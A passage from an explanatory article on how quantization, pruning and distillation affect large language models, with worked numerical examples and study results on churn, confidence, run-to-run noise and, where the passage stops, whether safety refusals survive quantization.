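# Compressing language models while keeping guarantees: whether distillation, pruning and quantization can yield trustworthy small models

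## What do distillation, pruning and quantization do to a language model?

Model compression makes a trained machine-learning model smaller or reduces the computation it needs, while keeping as much of its behaviour as possible. Engineers mainly use three methods to compress large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. Pruning deletes some of those numbers. Distillation trains a second, smaller model to imitate the first.

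Compression can greatly reduce the memory a model needs and make it faster. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 takes 54 GB of memory in the usual 16-bit format and 14.1 GB in a 4-bit one. It also reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B produces about 212 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second at 4 bits on one Nvidia H100 chip, against 136 at 16 bits. People who run models on their own machines therefore mostly run compressed ones. Most deployments of llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for this purpose, use quantized files, according to Kurt's *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026). Developers also release distilled models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models distilled from R1.

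People usually place their trust in the original full-size, full-precision model, because the developer has tested its accuracy and safety. Whether those test results apply to the compressed model depends on what the compression changed.

### Weights, activations and perplexity

A language model is a very long calculation. Its weights, also called parameters, are constants in that calculation that stay fixed after training. Rose's *Quantization from the ground up* (2026) opens with the smallest case, in which an input of 2.0 multiplied by a weight of 0.5 gives 1.0. A real model arranges billions of such multiplications in layers, and each layer adds up the products and passes the sums to the next. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which Rose says is "not considered a big model", has 80 billion weights and takes up 159.4 GB, or about two bytes per weight.

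The sums that flow between layers are the activations. Unlike the weights, they are different for every text. The last layer produces one score, or logit, for each token in the model's vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. Small numerical changes can matter because of this loop. If a change leads to a different token, the input to every later step is different too, and the rest of the text may never match what it would have been without the change.

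Most papers on compression measure the damage by perplexity, which says how badly a model predicts a text that people have already written. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | earlier tokens) )

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the inverse of that is 64, and the cube root of 64 gives a perplexity of 4. This means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The measure takes little compute and is sensitive, but it depends only on the probability of each token that actually came next, averaged over all the text. A model could therefore become much worse on a rare kind of text with hardly any effect on its perplexity.

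### Quantization

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. It picks a step size, the scale s, and replaces each weight w by the closest multiple of it. For b bits, Rakka and colleagues give the symmetric version as

s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1),  q = round(w / s),  ŵ = s · q

The file stores the small integers q and the one scale s, and the software multiplies them together again when it needs the weight.

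To quantize the weights 0.82, −0.31, 0.07 and −1.12 to 4 bits, we can divide the largest magnitude, 1.12, by 2³ − 1 = 7, which gives a scale of 0.16. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 5.125, −1.94, 0.44 and −7, which round to 5, −2, 0 and −7. Multiplying these integers by the scale gives the quantized weights, 0.80, −0.32, 0 and −1.12. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights sum to −0.54 and the quantized ones to −0.64. No weight changed by more than half a step, 0.08, but the sum changed by 0.10 because the three nonzero errors are all negative.

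Kurt sets out a standard approximation that treats the rounding error as equally likely to fall anywhere within a step of size s. The error's variance is then s²/12. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter. Going from 16 bits to 8 therefore does little damage, and problems start at 4 bits and below.

With so few bits, even the conventions matter. Four bits can encode sixteen integers, and the formula above uses fifteen of them, −7 to 7. Other quantizers also use −8 and divide by 8, which makes the scale 0.14. The four weights then sum to −0.56 or −0.42, depending on whether 0.07, exactly half a step, is rounded up or down. If the largest weight had been +1.12, it would have needed the unavailable code 8, and the quantizer would have clipped it to 0.98. In *Signed Symmetric Quantization for Few-Bit Integers*, Colbert, Dash and colleagues (2026) used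 the sign of the scale to assign the spare code to either the positive or the negative weights. On Llama3 8B at 2 bits, that choice alone raised the share of downstream accuracy retained from 65.4% to 75.1%. Two 2-bit versions of the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

A single very large weight also makes the grid coarser for every weight that shares its scale. GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, limits this effect by giving each small block of weights its own scale. In the older 4-bit type Q4_0, each block has 32 weights and one 16-bit scale, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_1 also stores an offset for each block, so the grid can shift to fit weights that are unevenly spread around zero. Colbert and colleagues measured the offset's effect by running Llama3 8B on a server processor, where Q4_0 used 9% less memory than Q4_1 and generated text about twice as fast.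 The newer "K-quants" group weights into super-blocks of 256 and store scales for smaller groups inside them, often quantizing those scales as well.

Kurt tested such files on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The smallest 3-bit K-quant, Q3_K_S, cut the file size by 77%, raised perplexity from 7.32 to 8.96 and lowered the average score over five benchmarks from 69.47 to 65.49. The drop varied widely by benchmark. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, fell from 77.63 to 68.31, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell only from 72.51 to 71.87.

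Round-to-nearest treats every weight alone. GPTQ, the method that Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced in *GPTQ*, tries to preserve what a layer computes. For each layer it looks for rounded weights Ŵ that make

‖WX − ŴX‖²

small, where W holds the original weights and X the activations that enter the layer when the model processes some sample text. It rounds the weights in order, and after each rounding it adjusts the weights still to come so that they cancel the error.

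In the four-weight example, when the inputs are always equal, the update shares each error evenly among the remaining weights. Rounding 0.82 down to 0.80 leaves 0.02 to make up, so the other three weights each rise by a third of that. By the time the algorithm reaches the third weight, it has grown from 0.07 to 0.085, which is just over half a step, so it rounds up to 0.16 instead of down to 0. The rounded weights are 0.80, −0.32, 0.16 and −1.12. Their sum is −0.48, which is 0.06 away from the original sum, compared with 0.10 for plain rounding.

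The third weight is now further from its original value than plain rounding would have left it, so GPTQ does worse than plain rounding on an input where only the third number is non-zero. This matters for trust because GPTQ improves accuracy on inputs that resemble the sample text but reduces it on inputs that do not.

On the text that Frantar and colleagues tested, GPTQ made the model much smaller with little loss in quality. OPT-175B, an open model from Meta with 175 billion weights, had a perplexity of 8.34 on a set of Wikipedia articles. Plain rounding to 4 bits raised it to 10.54, and GPTQ raised it only to 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model useless, with a perplexity in the thousands, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.68.

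AWQ makes lighter use of the sample text. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that a small fraction of the weights, at most about 1%, matters far more than the rest, and that activation size identifies them better than weight size does. Keeping 1% of the weight channels in a 3-bit OPT-6.7B at 16 bits lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.39 when they chose the channels by activation, but only to 22.37 when they chose by weight. The original model's perplexity was 10.86. Mixing two formats is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. If the third input in the example were the important one, doubling its weight of 0.07 would give 0.14, which rounds to 0.16. Halving the input makes the effective weight 0.08, an error of 0.01 instead of 0.07. The scale doesn't change because −1.12 is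 still the largest weight in magnitude in the group. A factor of 2 on the important channels lowered OPT-6.7B's perplexity to 11.92, but a factor of 4 gave 12.36, because large factors begin to raise the scale and so round the other weights more coarsely. AWQ therefore searches for the best factors layer by layer.

Both methods need a calibration sample, a small set of texts that shows which activations are typical. ("Calibration" here does not refer to whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.) GPTQ used 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens from a collection of web pages, about 262,000 tokens in all. Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ can overfit this sample and distort what the model learned about other kinds of text. They argue that AWQ runs less risk because it uses the sample only to measure the average magnitude of each channel. Random web pages presumably contain few requests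 that a chat model should refuse, so the procedure gives no special protection to the weights behind a refusal.

Round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ all start from a finished model, whereas quantization-aware training includes the rounding in training. As *Attn-QAT* (2026) describes it, the forward pass rounds the inputs of each matrix multiplication and converts them straight back to high precision, a step known as fake quantization, so the model trains with the rounding errors it will have in use. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would give training no information about how to adjust the weights. The backward pass therefore uses a "straight-through" estimate, which treats the rounding as if it had changed nothing. Over many steps, the weights move to values that still work once rounded. This can make very low precisions usable, but Rakka and colleagues judge that the computing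 and memory it requires limit its use for large models, and that rounding after training remains the most common method. The extra training can also change the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to rounding, which makes its relation to the original looser.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to exactly zero. The main methods differ in how they choose those weights, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) expresses the choice as three objectives. S denotes the set of deleted weights.

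- Magnitude pruning minimizes Σ w² over S, which simply means deleting the smallest weights.
- Wanda minimizes Σ w² · E[x²] over S, where x is the input that the weight multiplies and E is the average over a calibration sample.
- SparseGPT approximately minimizes E‖(W − Ŵ)x‖², the expected squared change in the layer's output, and may alter the surviving weights to do it.

The last quantity is the one that matters for the layer. Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs. Wanda accounts for how large each input tends to be, and SparseGPT also accounts for how the inputs vary together.

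Pruning half of the example's four weights by magnitude deletes 0.07 and −0.31. This leaves 0.82 − 1.12 = −0.30, a shift of 0.24 from the original −0.54 and more than twice the shift from rounding. Wanda makes the same choice when the inputs are equal, but in real models they are not. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, building on the finding that a few activations in large models are about 100 times the typical size. If the third input were one of these, the weight 0.07 would score 0.07 × 100 = 7, the highest of the four, and Wanda would keep it and delete 0.82 and −0.31.

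SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) goes through a layer column by column, adjusting weights further along the row to compensate for each deletion. With the same two weights deleted and all inputs equal, it would change −1.12 to −1.36, returning the sum to −0.54. As with GPTQ, the correction holds for the inputs it was computed for. If only the fourth input is active, the output is off by 0.24, whereas magnitude pruning would have left it unchanged.

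| Version of the four weights | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Sum, all inputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | −0.31 | 0.07 | −1.12 | −0.54 |
| 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 0.80 | −0.32 | 0 | −1.12 | −0.64 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ's correction | 0.80 | −0.32 | 0.16 | −1.12 | −0.48 |
| Half pruned by magnitude | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | −1.12 | −0.30 |
| Half pruned, SparseGPT's correction | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | −1.36 | −0.54 |

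In large models, accuracy after pruning depends heavily on the method. On OPT-175B, Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% of the weights and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%, while SparseGPT removed 50 to 60% with little loss. Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights of Meta's LLaMA models and averaged accuracy over seven tasks. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA scored 59.99 before pruning, 46.94 after magnitude pruning, 54.21 after Wanda and 54.94 after SparseGPT. The 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 scored 67.08 before pruning, 67.03 after Wanda and 67.28 after SparseGPT. Larger models can lose more of their weights without losing accuracy, so pruning is less useful for shrinking a model that is already small.

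All these figures come from unstructured pruning, which may delete any weight and leaves scattered zeros that are hard for hardware to exploit. Structured pruning removes whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. This leaves a smaller matrix that any chip can multiply faster, but it harms the model more for the same number of weights removed. 2:4 sparsity is a compromise that leaves at most two non-zero weights in every four consecutive weights, a pattern that recent Nvidia chips can speed up. Under this rule, the score of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA still fell to 48.53 with Wanda and 50.60 with SparseGPT.

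### Distillation

Quantization and pruning edit the original. Distillation builds a new model, the student, and trains it to reproduce the outputs of the original, which in this setting goes by the name of teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. Ordinary training rewards a model only for the probability it puts on the correct answer. The student learns from the teacher's whole list of probabilities, and the loss to minimize is the cross-entropy

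L = −Σₖ qₖ · log pₖ

where qₖ is the teacher's probability for option k and pₖ the student's. For a language model the options are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the loss adds up over every position in the text. It reaches its minimum when the two lists are identical. Developers often mix it with the ordinary loss on real data, in proportions α and 1 − α.

The teacher's small probabilities carry much of the information. Hinton and colleagues point out that a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to be mistaken for that than for a carrot. Such ratios show how the teacher generalizes. To give the small probabilities more influence on training, the method divides the teacher's and student's logits by a "temperature" T above 1 before the softmax, which flattens both distributions. In a test on handwritten digits, the teacher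 made 67 errors and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. A network of that smaller size made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher at a temperature of 20.

Hinton and colleagues also removed every example of the digit 3 from a student's training set. After they corrected one number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" when shown other digits. A student can therefore acquire abilities that people would not discover by reading its training examples.

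A variant that needs less computation trains the student on text written by the teacher instead of on the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016) developed it for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences, but that loss is a sum over far too many possible sentences to compute. So they replaced the sum with the best single sentence that a search through the teacher's outputs could find, and trained the student on it as if it were ordinary data. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, lists two other names for the variant: "hard" distillation, because each target is a single token, and "offline" distillation, because the teacher can write all its text beforehand.

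Training a student on only the teacher's top choice loses information about the other options. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student trained on all three probabilities minimizes its loss by matching them. A student trained on only the top choice minimizes its loss by giving that token a probability of 1, so training pushes it towards more confidence than the teacher had. Training on many random samples from the teacher would restore the proportions on average, but takes far more text. In Kim and Rush's German-to-English translation experiments, the single sentence used in place of the teacher's full distribution had an average probability of only 1.3% under the teacher.

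This variant is popular because anyone who can query the teacher can collect its text, without access to its internals. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 demonstrations that they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500.

Distillation is the hardest of the three methods to provide guarantees for. Quantization rounds each weight to within a known distance of the original, and a pruned layer can be compared with the layer it came from. A distilled student may have a different number of layers from its teacher, and it shares no weights with the teacher in any useful sense. The two models are linked only by how closely their outputs matched on the training texts, and Hinton and colleagues note that even there a small model typically cannot match the teacher exactly.

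### What "as trustworthy as the original" can mean

Someone who calls a compressed model as trustworthy as the original could be making any of five claims. From weakest to strongest:

1. The two models have the same average score on some test, or nearly so.
2. They give the same answers, item by item, so that gains on some questions cannot hide losses on others (researchers call the share of items that change sides churn).
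3. They produce harmful or false output at the same rates, for instance when a user asks for dangerous instructions or repeats a popular myth.
4. The compressed model's error rate on new inputs stays below a stated limit, with a stated probability that the limit is wrong.
5. There is no input at all on which the two models differ. Lossless coding, which packs the same weights into fewer bits and restores them exactly, achieves this by design; for a rounded or pruned model, someone would have to prove it.

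The claims are ordered by how much each one rules out. The fifth implies all the others, but otherwise a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, two models can agree on every question of a mathematics exam and still refuse dangerous requests at different rates, because the exam contains no such requests.

The four weights illustrate the gap between the first two. Suppose their sum is the score of one token and its only rival has a score of −0.60. The original weights sum to −0.54, which gives the first token a probability of 51.5%. Round-to-nearest lowers the score to −0.64 and the probability to 49.0%. This would barely change perplexity, but a system that always picks the more likely token would now give the other answer. Across whole benchmarks, Kurt's largest 3-bit file, Q3_K_L, averaged 68.78 against the original's 69.47. It scored slightly above the original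 on following instructions (79.14 against 78.93) but 3.6 points below it on school mathematics, so the average understates the loss for a user who needs mathematics.

Nearly all the evidence so far bears on the first claim. Researchers evaluated GPTQ, AWQ, Wanda and SparseGPT on perplexity and benchmark accuracy, which were reasonable measures of whether a method worked at all. Frantar and colleagues acknowledged the limit of these measures in 2022, writing that the effects of compression on secondary measures, particularly bias, deserved a thorough study.

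A sixth claim, the only one about a model's inner workings, is that explanations of the original model still apply to the compressed one. Researchers often explain a model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split the model's activations into features that people can interpret, such as one that responds to words beginning with S. They train the SAE on one model's activations, and pruning or rounding shifts those activations. The features can then stop explaining the model correctly, even if its answers stay the same. Gupte and colleagues warn that this can happen without any obvious sign, and that standard language benchmarks may not detect it.

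## Does a compressed model give the same answers?

Two models with the same average score can still disagree on many questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure this in compressed models using churn, the share of answers that change between right and wrong. The paper calls these changes "flips". Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, average accuracy moved by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, GPTQ at 8 bits, caused almost no flips.

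The flip count excludes answers that moved from one wrong option to another. Including them would raise the multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%. Pruning had a similar effect. As Wanda deleted more of Llama2-13B's weights, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, barely changed while flips rose steadily. Perplexity, also an average, can hide changes in the same way.

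Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely matches the benchmark. But someone who has checked the original model's answers one by one can't assume that those checks hold for the compressed model. Dutta and colleagues also used GPT-4 to grade models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than their originals.

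Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in published test results. The survey covers 1,707 cases, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task, for models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0% and the median net change was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. The median of the per-case ratios was 3.85. In 145 cases the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they differed on individual items. The most extreme of these cases was a 7-billion-parameter model on a 198-question MMLU subject, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

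Newer compressed models changed less. Median churn was 13.7% among files that volunteers made from 2023-era models and 4.8% among one vendor's versions of Llama 3.1. Net change fell by about the same proportion, so churn was about 5.2 times net change in both groups. Singh warns that these cases include only what people chose to publish, and that the vendor ran its own tests.

The ratio also depends on the length of the test. If 12% of answers switch between right and wrong, with both directions equally likely, the net change has a standard deviation of √(0.12/200), or about 2.4 points, on 200 questions and 0.35 points on 10,000. Many of the net changes in the survey could therefore be due to chance, and longer tests would tend to give a higher ratio.

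### GPTQ and AWQ on the same calibration samples

Singh also compared two compressed versions of the same model with each other. Singh quantized four models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, five times with each method. Each time, both methods used the same new sample of 128 web texts for calibration, so any difference between the two versions could not have come from the texts. Singh then tested every version on MMLU (14,042 questions) and on 1,000 of the school math problems in GSM8K.

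On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.28% when quantized with GPTQ and 73.70% with AWQ, a difference of 0.58 points. But 9.12% of the problems were right only with GPTQ and 8.54% only with AWQ, so 17.66% changed between right and wrong (the churn). Including problems that both versions got wrong in different ways, 28.7% of the answers differed.

| Model | Test | Gap between methods (points) | Churn | Largest spread over five samples (points) | Did the ranking reverse? |
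|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 1.2 | 18.8% | 4.1 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 9.7 | 29.4% | 3.3 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 3.1 | 18.8% | 6.4 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.8 | 20.9% | 3.4 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.6 | 11.3% | 1.6 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 17.7% | 4.8 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 1.7 | 18.0% | 4.0 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 18.1% | 3.3 | Yes |

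In five of the eight comparisons, whether GPTQ or AWQ scored higher depended on the calibration sample. In seven, at least one method's accuracy varied more between samples than the two methods' averages differed. A developer who runs each method once and releases the higher-scoring model may be choosing the one that happened to get a more favorable sample.

The MMLU results are the stronger evidence. Three of the five reversals are on GSM8K, in comparisons where the average gap was at most about 1.25 standard errors, so 1,000 problems were too few to tell which method was better. On MMLU, the spread between samples was at least 5.5 standard errors, and the ranking still reversed for two of the four models. Averaging over all five samples was more reliable. When Singh resampled both the items and the calibration runs, the ranking by average score changed less than 5% of the time in six of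 the eight comparisons.

### Why some answers change

Whether an answer changes depends on its decision margin, the distance between the model's preferred answer and the runner-up. Suppose the original gives its top two options the scores z₁ and z₂, and compression shifts these by e₁ and e₂. The two options swap places when

e₂ − e₁ > z₁ − z₂

The right-hand side is the margin. If compression changes no score by more than ε, it cannot change an answer whose margin is above 2ε. Rounding changed the answer in the four-weight example because it lowered the preferred token's score by 0.10 and the margin was only 0.06. With a margin of 0.16, the answer would have stayed the same.

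Dutta and colleagues measured margins as differences in probability. On MMLU, the chat version of Llama2-70B had an average margin of 0.758 when its answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers should therefore change more often, and they did, with one 4-bit method changing 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, cite a similar result by Hua and colleagues on 50 quantized models, where high-uncertainty responses to bias tests were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

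This helps explain why gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a question with four options has three wrong answers and only one right one. For the smallest Llama2 chat model, 4-bit GPTQ changed 9.3% of the right answers and 15.3% of the wrong ones. On a test of 1,000 questions, half of which the original model gets right, these rates would turn about 47 right answers wrong and change about 77 wrong ones. If 40% of those 77 changed to the correct option, 31 answers would become right. Accuracy would then fall by 1.6 points, and churn would be 7.8%.

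For the changes to cancel exactly, about 61% of the wrong answers that change would have to become right. Dutta and colleagues say only that the share is typically above a third, so their account explains a rough balance better than an exact one. When the margin is small, the runner-up may often be the correct option, which would raise the share.

### Long answers

In a multiple-choice test, one comparison between options decides each answer. In a long answer, every token is another chance for the two models to diverge. Suppose that, given the same text so far, they choose the same next token 99.9% of the time, and that each token is independent of the others. The probability that they write an identical 1,000-token answer is then

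0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Half the answers would diverge within the first 693 tokens. For 99% of the answers to stay identical, the models could disagree on only about one token in 100,000.

Real tokens are not independent, and small margins probably cluster in the harder answers. If all the disagreements fell in half of the answers, at twice the average rate, 57% of all answers would be identical instead of 37%. Different wording can also lead to the same conclusion. Still, when Dutta and colleagues tested large models on GSM8K, where the model writes out several steps of reasoning, 12 to 30% of the final answers flipped under one family of 8-bit and 4-bit methods. On TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions, only 2 to 4% flipped. TriviaQA was also the easier test, so the length of the answers may not be the only reason for the difference.

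### How often the original disagrees with itself

Even the original model does not always give the same answer twice, including when the software always picks the most probable token. The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small number is lost to rounding when added to the large one. Adding the small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. A chip adds up thousands of products for each activation, and the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. The batch size varies with how busy the server is. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this variation as the main reason that online models answer the same request differently.

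Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9.15 points on a 30-problem mathematics competition and 1.04 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers, these fell to 0 and 0.12. In one example, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another the two were almost exactly tied, with "have" just ahead.

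Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, counted such changes token by token. They ran a model with half a billion parameters on 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. In float16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits than bfloat16, 62 choices (0.19%) changed. All 62 had a margin below 0.05, though only 4.3% of all choices had margins that small. Repeating the run with each text alone changed nothing, so batching caused the changes. On another run, 320 choices changed in bfloat16 and none in 32-bit numbers. The effect adds up over whole answers. On GSM8K, 53.8% of a small model's answers differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes.

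This noise probably explains little of the churn in compressed models on the multiple-choice tests in Dutta and colleagues' main comparison. Their 8-bit GPTQ models barely differed from the originals, so noise alone can't account for flips of up to 13.6% under the other schemes. This reasoning doesn't extend to their GSM8K results, because small differences can spread through a long answer. Rerunning the original model under varied conditions and counting the flips measures the noise directly. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models that choose between options, does this by changing the batch size and the order of the inputs.

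A single rerun is not enough, though, because the effect of batching can vary with text length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on one model's scores for 512-token texts but shifted the margin in more than half of the choices for 256-token texts. Engineers can remove the noise with software that fixes the order of additions, but the same paper reports that this makes the model about half as fast. Yuan and colleagues' alternative, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits and does all calculations in 32 bits.

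The scoring rules can matter even more than the arithmetic. Singh used two standard answer filters to score the same 1,000 GSM8K outputs from an uncompressed Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was 23.2% with the stricter filter and 56.6% with the other, largely because the stricter one rejected answers with a dollar sign before the number. A churn figure is meaningful only if the same filter scored both models.

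### Lost facts and misplaced confidence

Changed answers would do less harm if the compressed model assigned them low confidence, since software could then set them aside. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 compression methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. On PopQA, a set of factual questions grouped by how well known their subjects are, mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ or deleting 30% of the weights with Wanda, turned 22 to 35% of previously right answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had answered only 26% of the questions correctly before compression, so the loss amounts to roughly 6 to 9 questions in every 100.

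On PopQA, a compressed model lost a larger share of its right answers about well-known subjects than about obscure ones, though one might expect the reverse. When Wu and colleagues removed 5% of the layers, the model lost 38 to 40% of its right answers about better-known subjects and 19.1% of those about obscure ones. It still answered questions about famous subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones, because it had started with many more right answers there. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of factual questions, so it may depend partly on how PopQA was built.

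Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability per token of each answer, rescaled using held-out questions to match how often the model was right. Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in the newly wrong answers was about 0.4 to 0.6, so a rule that kept every answer with confidence above 0.5 would accept many of them.

Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, can miss this. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error often fell under compression, but it fell most when the model had collapsed. A model that is almost never right still has a very low calibration error if it reports almost no confidence.

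In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) measured how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones and got a more favourable result. They tested six quantization methods on models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the total number of bits in the model, but the separation was best for medium-sized models at 4 bits. The two findings are compatible because uncertainty can rank answers well overall while fairly high confidence is still given to the answers that compression has just made wrong, which matter most to someone who relied on the original model.

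### Can the damage be forecast?

If the size of a model and the number of bits determined the damage, developers could look it up before compressing anything. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed a formula for the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) that quantization adds after training:

added loss = C · (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) · exp(−P / c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after quantization. C, a, b and c are positive constants that Kumar and colleagues fitted to 465 training runs. According to the formula, the added loss grows exponentially as bits are removed. It also grows with the amount of training data, and because a and b are similar, it depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter at a given precision. Past some point, further training would make the quantized model worse. Kumar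 and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into its weights, so rounding them does more harm. They checked the predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, studied much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. They found that damage from quantization depended less on the amount of data than on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage stayed nearly constant through about 10 trillion tokens and then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

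They then trained their own small models. Models with 160 million parameters, trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, all ended with similar damage once the learning rate had come down. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' analysis with a different learning-rate schedule, the damage grew more slowly with data in a 70-million-parameter model and stayed level in the larger one. The amount of data may still matter somewhat, but a formula that omits the training schedule will mislead.

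The compression method and the task matter as well. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran more than 800 evaluations of 76 quantized models. They measured retention, the share of the original's above-chance score that the quantized model keeps. For the Qwen3 family with GPTQ, retention was:

| Bits per weight | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
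| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Within one model family and one quantization method, model size and bit width are a fair guide to how much performance a model keeps. On average, 8 bits is safe, 2 bits destroys performance, and larger models lose less in between. Size and bit width are not a reliable guide across methods or families. At 3 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept 40.0% of its score with round-to-nearest, 82.3% with GPTQ and 91.6% with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision. With round-to-nearest, Llama-2-7B kept 60.0% and the slightly larger Llama-3-8B only 39.3%. Reasoning and factual knowledge generally suffered more than common sense.

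Zhou and colleagues could account for much of this variation by comparing the activations of the original and quantized models. When two quantized versions differed only in their number of bits, the one whose activations were closer to the original's had higher retention 98.3% of the time. When they differed only in method, this was true 87 to 89% of the time. But the comparison can be made only after the model has been quantized, and it ranks versions without predicting their scores. It also concerns average scores, which are a poor measure of churn. Even in Llama2-70B, the largest model in Dutta and colleagues' study, 3 to 8% of the answers flipped at 4 bits.

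## Do refusals, truthfulness and fairness survive compression?

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, avoid repeating popular falsehoods and avoid judging people by stereotypes. Most tests of compressed models measure knowledge and reasoning instead. Kadadekar (2026) found in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that safety does not always hold up when quality does, so developers cannot use quality tests in place of safety tests.

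### Quality can hold while refusals fall

Kadadekar tested 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Six versions were baselines, and the other 45 were GGUF, AWQ or GPTQ files. The quality measures included BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how close an answer is to a reference answer. The safety tests included AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions that a model should refuse.

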